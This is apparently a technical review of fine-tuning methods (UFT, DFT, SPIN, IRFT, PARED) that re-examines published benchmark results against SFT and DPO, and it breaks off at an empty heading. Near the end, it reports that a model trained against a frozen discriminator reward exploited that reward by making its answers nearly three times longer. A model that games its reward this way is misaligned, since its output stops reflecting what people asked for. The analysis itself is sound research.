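At first, training pushes up the probability of a demonstration twice as strongly as that of a response scored 0.75. It leaves a response scored 0.5 alone and lowers the probability of one scored 0.25. Once the log-probabilities of the demonstration and the response scored 0.75 have each risen by 100 nats, the push on the demonstration is about 14 times as strong, because the other response has nearly reached its target and the demonstration has no finite target.

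The row for 0.5 shows the closest thing in UFT to a pull towards the reference model. If a response with this score becomes more likely than it was before training, the loss lowers its probability, and if it becomes less likely, the loss raises it. So when UFT trains on a mixture, the answers with middling ratings provide some restraint, but the demonstrations provide none.

UFT also weakens the contrast between rated responses. At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen response of a pair up and the rejected one down equally hard. If the same two responses have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, UFT pushes both up, by 0.2β and 0.1β. This is a shared upward push of 0.15β plus a contrast of 0.05β in each direction. The shared push trains the model to produce answers like those in the file, as a demonstration does, and only the smaller contrast trains it to prefer one response over the other.

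### How HelpSteer2 ratings become scores

The scaling determines how much of the rated data the loss pushes upward. In the UNA paper, Wang and colleagues divide each rating by 4 to put it between 0 and 1, then apply the weights given earlier for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These weights add up to 1.9, yet the paper places the combined reward between 0 and 1, so the description must omit another rescaling, most simply a division by 1.9.

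The average HelpSteer2 response scores 0.77 with that division but 1.47 without it, which would give the typical rated response a higher target than any demonstration. The rest of this analysis assumes the division because it is the natural way to get the stated range.

The average rated response scores 0.77 and gets an initial upward push of 0.136β, a little over half of what a demonstration gets. Even an answer rated 2 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 3 for coherence, all out of 4, scores 0.56 and gets a small upward push. Coherence raises the total. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that it averages 3.64, because modern models seldom write incoherently. With coherence at that level, training pushes a response down only when helpfulness and correctness fall below about 1.5.

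If correctness correlates with coherence about as strongly as helpfulness does, the standard deviations and correlations in the HelpSteer2 paper imply that the scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.26. A response one standard deviation below average would then score about 0.5, and the loss would do almost nothing to raise or lower its probability.

### A score borrowed from another scale

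A demonstration's score of 1 is meaningful only relative to the other scores in the file. Assigning it amounts to predicting that the HelpSteer2 raters would have given the UltraChat answer a 4 for each of helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had to work hard to get raters to agree on a common scale, even within one dataset. In the first round, agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 on a version of Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They clarified the guidelines, had each annotator rate the two responses to a prompt one after the other, recruited extra raters where the first three disagreed, and excluded about half of all annotations. These steps raised κ to 0.791. Annotators at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote 5.9% of the responses, which were rated in the same way as the rest rather than automatically given a 4.

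If the raters would also have given the average UltraChat answer 0.77, its score of 1 in the merged file is 0.23 too high, nearly one standard deviation of the real ratings. A HelpSteer2 answer that earned 0.9 gets a weaker push than a demonstration that deserved 0.6. The push on the rated answer also falls to zero after a gain of about 220 nats.

Style makes this worse because it coincides with the score. ChatGPT wrote all the UltraChat answers, whereas NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the HelpSteer2 responses and Mixtral wrote most of the rest. Anything that marks an answer as ChatGPT's, such as a favourite opening or a closing summary, therefore goes with a score of 1, while the HelpSteer2 responses average 0.77. The prompts differ too, so training never compares the two styles on the same question. The model can still lower the loss by making ChatGPT's habits more likely everywhere, whether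 or not raters would like them.

ChatGPT's answers may well be better than those of the older models in HelpSteer2, in which case the style bonus favors the better answers. SFT also copies its demonstrations' habits, but UFT trains on the demonstrations' assumed scores of 1 alongside the actual ratings and treats the two as equivalent. When SFT and preference tuning are separate rounds, the ratings come last and are not mixed with assumed scores, although mediocre demonstrations still shape the model that enters the preference round.

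The remedy seems to require fairly little work. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models on HelpSteer2 that predict the ratings of a new response. Scoring the demonstrations with one of these models would put them on roughly the same scale, with the usual reward-model errors. A demonstration scored 0.8 would get a weaker push than one scored 1, and its target would be finite.

### Targets that do not add up to one

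Without β log Z(x), a score fixes a response's final probability without regard to the other responses. The implied score equals s only when

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · [s/(1 − s)]^(1/β).

The right-hand side must sum to 1 over all possible responses. If only some responses have scores, their terms must sum to at most 1, and the unscored responses make up the remainder.

When β = 1 and a prompt has two possible answers, each with reference probability 0.5, a model can match both scores only if half the sum of their odds is 1. Scores of 0.6 and ⅓ meet this condition, since their odds are 1.5 and 0.5. Scores of 0.75 and 0.25 don't, because they give 1.67. If both answers are good and score 0.75, the result is 3, and the best the model can do is leave both probabilities at 0.5, which implies scores of 0.5. No model can satisfy a full set of scores that are all above 0.5, however good the answers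 are. Adding a demonstration always breaks the condition, because at s = 1 the odds are infinite.

This mostly doesn't matter for the rows actually in the file, because real responses are so improbable. Two responses with reference log-probabilities of −300 can each gain 110 nats, and their combined probability is still negligible. It becomes a problem when the model generalises, as it should, and treats other decent answers to the same prompt in the same way.

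Suppose the reference is the pretrained model, and it gives all decent answers to a prompt a combined probability of 1%. That total can't rise above 100%, so the answers' average gain in log-probability, weighting each by its reference probability, is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.01 that is an implied score of 0.51. Reaching the average HelpSteer2 rating would take a gain of about 120 nats. A few memorised responses might gain that much, but ordinary good answers can't. If the reference were instead an SFT model that nearly always gives a decent answer, the limit would be close to 0.

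So the implied score of an ordinary answer stays near 0.5, regardless of how a rater would score it, and the gradient weight on similar answers stays close to its starting value of β(s − 0.5)/2. To a first approximation, UFT is SFT with a weight proportional to s − 0.5, which is negative when s is below 0.5. The offset is fixed at 0.5, although it should vary with the prompt.

This has odd effects on unusually easy or hard prompts. On an easy prompt, where both rated answers score above 0.9, UFT raises the probability of both and hardly distinguishes them. On a hard one, where the answers score 0.45 and 0.2, it lowers both at the start. DPO would raise the better answer relative to the worse one in either case. UFT still trains a demonstration for the hard prompt toward a score of 1, even if raters would have given it 0.45 too.

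*GIFT* properly removes the offset, β log Z(x). Wang samples a group of responses to each prompt, usually 16, subtracts the group's average from both the implicit and the explicit rewards, and divides each by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average cancels the offset, much as DPO's subtraction does. This doesn't work for a single demonstration, because its reward is the group's average, so the difference is 0 and there is nothing to train on.

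### What the mixture ratio changes

Wang and colleagues at Salesforce tried several mixtures, each with 20,000 rated responses. These are the demonstrations' shares of the net upward push in each mixture, calculated from the initial pushes at the average score of 0.77.

| Demonstrations | Share of all rows | Share of the net upward push |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 44% | 59% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 65% |
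| 65,000 | 76% | 86% |
| 260,000 | 93% | 96% |

The balance between examples that share a feature matters more than these totals. Suppose 1,000 of the rated responses invent a source, and each is scored 0.25. Together they push this fault down by 125β. Suppose 5% of the demonstrations also invent a source, but nobody has marked them down for it. With 20,000 demonstrations, 1,000 have the fault and push it up by 250β, so the model learns to invent sources even though every rater objected. With 260,000 demonstrations, the upward push is 3,250β, 26 times the downward one.

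This calculation assumes that the network treats the fault as the same in both datasets and that a push on a response carries over fully to the fault. If so, 500 faulty demonstrations are enough to cancel the ratings. That is 2.5% of a set of 20,000 but only about 0.2% of a set of 260,000, so a larger set has to be much cleaner for the ratings to have the same effect.

The balance can shift during training. If the faulty responses in both datasets gain 100 nats, the push from each demonstration falls to 0.11β, the push from each low-rated response grows to 0.19β, and the break-even number rises from 500 to nearly 1,800. Gains that large are plausible for long responses but unlikely for short ones. Scoring each faulty demonstration 0.25, as raters would have, would work sooner because both datasets would then push the fault down from the first step, at any ratio.

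## Experiments on demonstrations with no contrasting response

If demonstrations contain a usable reward signal, a loss derived from it should produce a better model than plain SFT on the same data. Several groups have made this comparison, but the results are hard to interpret because a new loss also changes how far each training step moves the model and which tokens it favours. Either change could improve the model by itself.

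### UFT against SFT on 20,000 examples

Wang and colleagues at Salesforce trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 32B on 20,000 UltraChat examples, once with SFT and once with UFT. Both times they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. They then averaged each model's scores on two Hugging Face leaderboards, each with six benchmarks. The older leaderboard includes GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and the newer one includes IFEval.

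| Model and leaderboard | Before fine-tuning | SFT | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, newer | 28.61 | 29.87 | 30.09 |
| Mistral, older | 60.93 | 63.17 | 64.25 |
| Qwen, newer | 47.81 | 48.88 | 48.71 |
| Qwen, older | 77.38 | 77.91 | 78.19 |

UFT is ahead in three of the four rows, but by more than 0.3 points only with Mistral on the older leaderboard. Wang and colleagues say that UFT beats SFT on 10 of 14 tests with Qwen, but their tables show seven wins, two ties and five losses.

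A difference in learning rates could also explain the 1.08-point lead on Mistral, since SFT ran at 10⁻⁴ and UFT at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Wang and colleagues describe each as the best rate for its method. An appendix gives Mistral's scores at other rates, so we can compare the two methods at the same rate (with β = 0.01 for UFT).

| Learning rate | SFT, newer | UFT, newer | SFT, older | UFT, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
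| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 29.45 | 29.32 | 62.96 | 62.46 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 29.60 | 28.99 | 63.28 | 63.40 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 29.75 | 30.09 | 63.72 | 64.25 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29.87 | 30.08 | 63.17 | 63.71 |

On the older leaderboard, SFT does best at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which cuts UFT's lead to 0.53 points, about half the headline figure. Most of the difference comes from GSM8K, where SFT scored 39.65 in the headline comparison but 44.47 at the lower rate, against 45.57 for UFT. The remaining GSM8K gap is about 15 of the test's 1,319 problems. On the newer leaderboard, UFT's lead grows slightly, from 0.22 to 0.34. Over all twelve benchmarks, its lead falls from 0.65 to 0.44.

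Even 0.44 may overstate UFT's advantage over SFT. Wang and colleagues report only one score per setting, so we can't measure the noise directly, but it looks large. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, changing β from 0.01 to 0.1 raised UFT's newer-leaderboard average by 0.82, almost entirely because of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. UFT also had more chances to score well by luck, since the appendices list 16 settings for it and five for SFT.

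The best sign of a real advantage is on IFEval, where UFT beat SFT by 0.2 to 3.0 points at all four matched learning rates. Results on the conversational benchmarks are mixed. Mistral scored higher on MT-Bench with UFT than with SFT (6.55 versus 6.33), but lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval (7.27 versus 8.07). With Qwen, UFT beat SFT on both benchmarks, although its MT-Bench score of 7.95 was no better than the 7.97 Qwen had before fine-tuning. The appendix has no learning-rate comparison for Qwen.

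So UFT can replace SFT and may be slightly better, but its one-point advantage mostly disappears. Even a clear advantage would not have shown that the scores were informative, because every example had the same score.

### Smaller steps before DPO

The other Wang and colleagues, at Fudan, tested the lower SFT learning rate they recommend as a substitute for the missing KL term. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. The lower rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama and 10⁻⁶ for Mistral. They also tried losses derived from two other divergences, Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

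| First stage | Llama, before DPO | Llama, after DPO | Mistral, before DPO | Mistral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, usual rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| SFT, lower rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson loss | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Hellinger loss | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

The lower SFT learning rate raised Mistral's score by only 1 point before DPO but by 5.9 points after it. If the learning rate caused this, SFT at the usual rate makes the model harder for DPO to improve, and the score before DPO gives little indication of the problem.

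The models in this comparison may differ in training details other than the rate. Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate models themselves, but for the usual rate they evaluated public models from the developers of SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The benefit also depends on the preference method. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the lower rate raised Mistral's score after DPO from 11.7 to 21.6 but reduced its score after SimPO from 22.6 to 14.9.

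Other work makes the general effect plausible. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that higher learning rates improve a new skill up to a point but increase forgetting, and that the model best at the new task isn't always the best overall. *InfoSFT* (2026) notes that multiplying every token's weight by the same constant only changes how far the model can move from its starting point, which in practice depends on the learning rate and the stopping time. Wang and colleagues also started DPO from models saved during SFT and concluded that 150 steps, or about 19,000 examples, were enough to bring the implicit reward into a reasonable range.

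A learning rate can also be too low. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), a model trained to label parts of speech avoided severe forgetting at the lowest of three learning rates but failed to learn the task.

### The Pearson and Hellinger losses

These two losses keep the reference model in the gradient, so they test Wang and colleagues' theory more directly. The right baseline is SFT at the lower learning rate, which Wang and colleagues also ran. Models trained with either loss scored below this baseline on AlpacaEval before DPO, but after DPO they scored above it by 0.2 to 0.7 points for Llama and 1.6 to 2.1 points for Mistral.

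Other measures agree less well. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Mistral's MT-Bench score after DPO rose from 6.5 to 6.8 for both losses. With GPT-4 as the judge, it fell from 7.0 to 6.7 for Pearson and to 6.0 for Hellinger.

Wang and colleagues take the improvement as support for restoring the KL term, but the derivatives of these losses suggest a simpler explanation, which is that training slows down on demonstrations the model has begun to learn. If we ignore a term for the value of the text so far, the Pearson loss multiplies the SFT gradient by 1 − d/2 and the Hellinger loss multiplies it by 1/(1 + d)², where d is again the log-ratio. Both factors are 1 at the start and fall to 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, by d = 1.

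Plain SFT might therefore do as well with an even lower learning rate or earlier stopping. A comparison at several lower rates would help to settle this, but the published results include only one lower rate for each model.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) is Wu and colleagues' token-weighted version of SFT. They compared it with ordinary SFT by training five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and testing them on five sets of harder problems. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, repeated the comparison on four of these models with an essentially equivalent loss. They also tried a version of SFT that skips every token whose probability is below 0.2. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

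| Model | SFT, Wu and colleagues | DFT, Wu and colleagues | SFT, Li and colleagues | DFT-type loss, Li and colleagues | SFT without unlikely tokens, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.33 | 11.02 | 6.49 | 10.56 | 10.33 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 9.82 | 18.15 | 11.10 | 19.11 | 18.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 18.01 | 31.58 | 17.00 | 32.75 | 32.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 23.62 | 37.15 | 22.67 | 36.51 | 38.16 |

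These gains are much larger than UFT's, and the learning rate doesn't explain them. Wu and colleagues tried four rates from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the smaller Qwen model, and DFT beat SFT at each one. DFT also scored higher with LoRA, at 32.90 compared with 16.87 for SFT.

Better demonstrations narrowed the gap between SFT and DFT. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with the wrong ones filtered out, SFT reached 29.16 and DFT 38.19. The new data raised SFT by 11 points and DFT by less than 7, as we would expect if part of DFT's benefit comes from ignoring flawed tokens. However, the two runs also differed in the number of passes over the data.

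DFT also did well on programming. Wu and colleagues trained on the highest-scoring response to each of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, SFT lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7. On mathematics problems with diagrams, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.66 after SFT and 37.54 after DFT.

The opposite happened on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answerable from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A model that hasn't learned a fact assigns the correct answer a low probability, so DFT barely trains on that answer.

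Li and colleagues at Illinois found the same pattern across subjects. Before fine-tuning, the larger Qwen model gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81, and the DFT-type loss did much better than plain SFT. For medical reasoning, the average was about 0.5, and the two losses performed alike. For puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, it was about 0.01, and plain SFT did better. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, DFT could outperform SFT when the dataset was too small for the difficulty of its examples, but had trouble fitting very complex examples.

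### A replication with smaller gains

Gan and colleagues reran SFT and DFT on 100,000 NuminaMath examples as baselines for GFT. Averaged over their six benchmarks, DFT beat SFT by 2.9 points on the smaller Qwen model, 3.2 on the larger one, and 0.8 on DeepSeekMath, but trailed it by 2.0 on Llama 3.2 3B. They used instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeekMath and Llama as starting points, whereas Wu and colleagues had used base models.

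For the smaller Qwen model, the original study and the replication report nearly the same score after DFT, but the replication's scores are about 15 points higher before fine-tuning and 17 points higher after SFT. Wu and colleagues measured 31.66 before fine-tuning, 43.76 after SFT and 64.89 after DFT on Math500, a sample from the MATH dataset. In the replication, Gan and colleagues measured 46.54, 60.66 and 64.35 on MATH.

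How the answers were sampled could explain this. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which means choosing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. A model that spreads its probability widely will then sometimes produce a poor token even when its most likely token is right. Wu and colleagues also found that DFT moves many token probabilities towards the extremes, which would reduce such errors. If Gan and colleagues sampled less randomly, the original model and the SFT model would have benefited most. This is only a guess, because a different prompt format could have a similar effect, but scoring all the models on their single most likely answer could test it. If the gap then shrinks, much of DFT's apparent gain in mathematical ability is an improvement in consistency.

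GFT also weights tokens by probability, but only tokens whose probability is below a threshold. With this weighting alone, the smaller Qwen model improved from 60.66 to 63.91 on MATH. Adding comparisons within groups of responses raised the score to 70.50, so most of GFT's advantage over SFT depended on comparisons that a single demonstration can't provide.

### Reward correction or better weights

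Wu and colleagues derived DFT as a correction to the implicit reward in SFT, which they say is weighted by 1/π. Their own experiments and those at Illinois give reasons to doubt that this correction is why DFT works.

The derivation covers whole responses, so the literal correction multiplies the loss by the probability of the whole response. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.75, against 15.92 before training. A long response has such a small probability that the multiplication leaves almost no training signal. The version that weights each token separately reached 31.58.

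This version has a reward interpretation because its gradient is the gradient of the token's probability. Training therefore maximises the expected number of tokens that the model would copy correctly, given the demonstration up to each token. But the model is rewarded as much for copying a bad demonstration as for copying a good one.

The result from skipping unlikely tokens is harder to reconcile with the reward correction. Li and colleagues got nearly the same gains while leaving the loss on all other tokens unchanged, including the 1/π factor that is supposed to be harmful. So it seems enough to stop training on tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Later papers mostly describe DFT as a way of weighting tokens. *SoFT* (2026) notes that DFT only rescales the updates towards the demonstrated token. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) writes SFT and DFT as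 two choices of token weight in one formula, and proposes a third that favours tokens neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

Staying close to the reference model doesn't explain the gains either. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT moves further from the pretrained model than SFT does. DFT's token weights reinforce themselves, because a token gets a larger weight as it becomes more likely.

*Success Can Still Fail* (2026) describes Anchored SFT as adding a real KL penalty to DFT, which pulls the model towards the pretrained one. Gan and colleagues tested it on the same four models. Compared with DFT, it raised the average over the six benchmarks by 1.8 points on the larger Qwen model and 1.6 on Llama, but lowered it by 6.1 on the smaller Qwen model and 4.1 on DeepSeekMath. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can therefore help, but these results don't support it as a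 general remedy for SFT.

A demonstration's quality is also a poor guide to its value for training. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compared four datasets of solutions to the same mathematics problems and found that high-reward data could make small models worse. This happened with both SFT and DFT, so the paper attributes it mainly to the data. A score of 1 may be accurate for a solution that a small model can't learn much from.

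*Forgetting* (2025) provides the best evidence here that demonstrations yield a useful reward. Taheri, Taban and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on part of the data, then ranked every token by how much its loss had fallen. This fall is the token's log-ratio, or its implicit reward with β = 1. They trained normally on the top 70 to 80% of tokens and lowered the probability of the rest, without rejected responses or human judgements.

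Taheri and colleagues report improvements over ordinary SFT of 4.49% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.28% for a 3-billion one and 8.25% for an 8-billion one. Ignoring the low-ranked tokens gave roughly half of the gain or less, and training the model to lower their probability gave the rest. So the log-ratio was informative enough to identify tokens worth training against, although it ranked tokens within demonstrations rather than whole answers.

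Performance suffered when Taheri and colleagues used zero as the cutoff for this reward, counting every token with a positive log-ratio as good and every other token as bad. They had to choose the cutoff by experiment instead.

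## Experiments that use the model's own responses as the contrast

A demonstration comes without a worse response, so these experiments use the training model's own response to the same prompt as the worse one. They label the demonstration "chosen" and the model's response "rejected", which puts the data in the format of preference data. Nobody has judged this synthetic rejected response, and it counts as worse only because the model wrote it.

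Early in training, it is reasonable to guess that the demonstration is better than the model's own response, since a good demonstration usually is. Comparing the two also cancels the β log Z(x) offset, which is a problem when a demonstration is used alone, and removes the need to assign the demonstration an arbitrary score of 1.

### Lowering the model's own samples

Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known version, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), in 2024. An earlier copy of the model writes the rejected responses, and training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the demonstration and the sample. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, arrived at nearly the same method through inverse reinforcement learning. They look for the reward whose best model gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The gradient of that objective is

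E[∇log π(y | x) − ∇log π(ỹ | x)],

where y is a demonstration and ỹ is a fresh sample from the model. They turn this into two algorithms. RFT (reward-learning fine-tuning) trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations above samples, then trains the language model on that reward. IRFT, the implicit version, has no reward model and raises the demonstration and lowers the sample directly. SPIN is the special case of IRFT in which the model rarely draws new samples.

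The gradient is the SFT gradient plus an extra term. When the samples come from the current model, the extra term averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so only the SFT gradient remains. Li and colleagues at Minnesota give an example in which their objective leaves some probability on undemonstrated responses and SFT leaves none. But the example assumes a bounded reward, and the difference comes from that bound, as it did for total variation.

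In practice, IRFT and SPIN differ from SFT because they put the gap between the two log-ratios into DPO's loss and reuse each batch of samples for many steps. The toy prompt with three responses shows the effect of both. After one SFT step, the model's probabilities are 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31, while the reference model's are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The table gives the average change in each logit from lowering the samples' probabilities, excluding the change from raising the probability of the demonstration (response 1).

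| Samples and weighting | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh samples, DPO's weights | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Samples saved from the reference, equal weights | +0.26 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Samples saved from the reference, DPO's weights | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

DPO's loss gives more weight to a pair when the sample's log-ratio is high. With fresh samples, it therefore pushes hardest to lower the probability of responses that training has already made more likely, which pulls the model back towards the reference. For small log-ratios, this pull is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), so IRFT with frequent sampling contains a mild form of the KL penalty that UFT lacks. Saved samples have the opposite effect, because making the old model's typical responses less likely moves the new model further from it.

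Li and colleagues tested IRFT on 50,000 UltraChat dialogues, using Pythia 1.4B and a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already been through SFT. These are the averages over the six benchmarks of the older Hugging Face leaderboard.

| Training | Rounds of sampling | Pythia 1.4B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT, 2 passes over the data | – | 37.27 | – |
| SPIN, 2 passes | 1 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
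| IRFT, 2 passes | 5 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| IRFT, 2 passes | 8 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| SPIN, 4 passes | 2 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| IRFT, 4 passes | 10 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| IRFT, 4 passes | 16 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

The Pythia differences are too small to mean much. Zephyr's gain of about 1.5 points is more convincing, but SPIN and the best version of IRFT finished 0.01 apart, and sampling more often didn't reliably help. Zephyr has no row for further SFT, but Li and colleagues cite the SPIN paper's finding that more SFT would only harm this model, so the contrast probably did contribute something.

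The evidence for RFT is weaker because the same public reward model picked the training data and judged the results. It selected the 10,000 best demonstrations from a larger set, and Pythia did better after RFT on them than after SFT.

### A reward from two checkpoints

Li and colleagues at Monash, who connect SFT to inverse Q-learning, use the model's own samples but don't label them as rejected. They run SFT on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a set of model-written demonstrations, and save a checkpoint halfway through. The finished model then generates its own answers to the same prompts. Each token in these answers receives the corrected reward described earlier, which is its log-probability under the finished model minus that under the halfway checkpoint.

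The algorithm sets how strongly to reinforce each token based on the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. Tokens that the second half of SFT made more likely therefore become even more likely, and the model keeps moving in the same direction as during SFT.

GPT-4o compared the results with the SFT model's answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent, with ties counting as half.

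| Base model | SPIN | Checkpoint reward | Same, without the halfway checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.5 | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 66.7 | 50.6 |

Without the halfway checkpoint, all four models lose their advantage over SFT, and two fall well below it. The reward is then only log π_SFT, which favours stopping early. Li and colleagues added the checkpoint to correct this bias. If the average token has a log-probability of −0.5 nats, a 20-token answer scores −10 and a 200-token answer scores −100, regardless of quality.

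Subtracting the halfway log-probability removes this penalty, since the difference can be positive or negative. It doesn't fully cancel the length bias, although Li and colleagues say it does. When the response comes from the SFT model, the expected reward at each token is the KL divergence between the SFT model and the halfway checkpoint, which is never negative, and a longer response has more of these terms to sum. The correction therefore replaces a strong bias towards short answers with a probably weaker one towards long answers. AI judges often favour long answers, and these win rates aren't adjusted for length, so length may account for part of the improvement.

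Assigning the reward token by token mattered a lot for Mistral. When Li and colleagues instead assigned the reward for the whole response at its end, Mistral won only 46.6% of comparisons, while Llama still won 57.9%.

### PARED: eight features and a discriminator

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) keeps updating its reward while the model trains, whereas the checkpoint reward stays fixed. Its method, PARED, reduces every response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from Gemma 3 27B, the shares of five topics found by a topic model, and the length in tokens. The discriminator, a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration, and the reward is log D.

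Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the model. The model samples four responses to each prompt, and the discriminator is retrained to distinguish recent and older samples from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then makes higher-reward responses more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Every sample is a negative example for the discriminator, but it can still receive a high reward if its features resemble a demonstration's. DPO, by contrast, lowers the probability of every rejected response relative to the preferred response in its pair.

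Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, answering each of 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, starting either from the public Instruct model or from a copy of it that had already undergone SFT on the same demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Instruct model on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its two verdicts disagreed.

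| Method | Starting from Instruct | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with saved samples as rejected responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

The 46.9% for DPO may reflect too little training rather than a failure of synthetic rejected responses. DPO ran for 250 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while SFT ran at 1.25 × 10⁻³, more than 600 times higher. Of the 800 comparisons with the Instruct model, 344 were ties after DPO and 139 after SFT, which is consistent with DPO having left most answers nearly unchanged. Running DPO at a higher learning rate would be a fairer test of synthetic rejected responses.

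After SFT, DPO and PARED both seem to learn more from the demonstrations. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain, because their 95% intervals overlap (78.9–84.7% for DPO and 83.0–88.2% for PARED), the judge never compared the two directly, and PARED trained for five times as many steps.

Two of PARED's eight reward features are quality ratings from a much larger model, and the demonstrations only determine how the features combine. Reinforcement learning on the two ratings alone is therefore the right control for measuring what the demonstrations contribute. Starting from the Instruct model, this control does as well as PARED. After SFT, PARED is 12 points ahead with Qwen, but when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, PARED's win rate was 61.8% and the control's was 75.9%. Using the demonstrations therefore sometimes gives better results than the ratings alone and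 sometimes worse.

PARED does better relative to SFT when there are fewer demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations, the win rate was 57.9% for SFT, 64.6% for PARED starting from the Instruct model, and 65.5% for PARED after SFT. In a separate run on UltraFeedback prompts, with 4,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, the win rate was 71.7% for PARED starting from the Instruct model and 56.1% for SFT.

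All of these numbers come from a single AI judge, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The judge's bias toward longer responses is a particular concern. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, PARED's win rate from the Instruct model rose from 72.1% to 84.6%. The two figures come from separate evaluation batches, but a gap this large suggests that matching the demonstrations' length can lower the win rate.

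### What happens when the reward stays frozen

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether refitting matters by freezing the discriminator after its first fit and training the SFT model against it. Mean response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, whereas with refitting it reached only 648. The demonstrations average 532 tokens. The win rate was 58.1% with the frozen discriminator, 85.8% with refitting, and 79.0% for SFT alone.

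The frozen discriminator had positive coefficients on length and on length squared for both audiences. A small preference for longer answers is harmless while all answers are about 500 tokens long, but reinforcement learning pushes length far beyond the range in the discriminator's training data. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's responses above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time. A refitted discriminator would have learned from the new samples that very long answers are not demonstrations.

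Removing length from the features also solved the problem, with the frozen version then winning 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. This works when someone knows which feature the model will exploit. That is fairly easy to check with eight named features, but harder with an implicit reward over raw text, because it has no coefficients to inspect.

The reward also helped little in choosing among answers at test time. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the answer with the highest reward beat another chosen at random only 58.2% of the time. For adults the figure was 54.1%, with an interval that includes 50%. Yet the same discriminators ranked a GPT-5.1 demonstration above a GPT-OSS answer in 83% of random pairs for adults and 91% for children.

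The 16 answers were rather alike, so there was little to gain from choosing among them. The discriminator had also learned to tell GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS, and the differences between those models may be of little use for choosing among answers that GPT-OSS wrote. A control experiment supports this. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from about 88% to 68%.

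### A weak response over a weaker one

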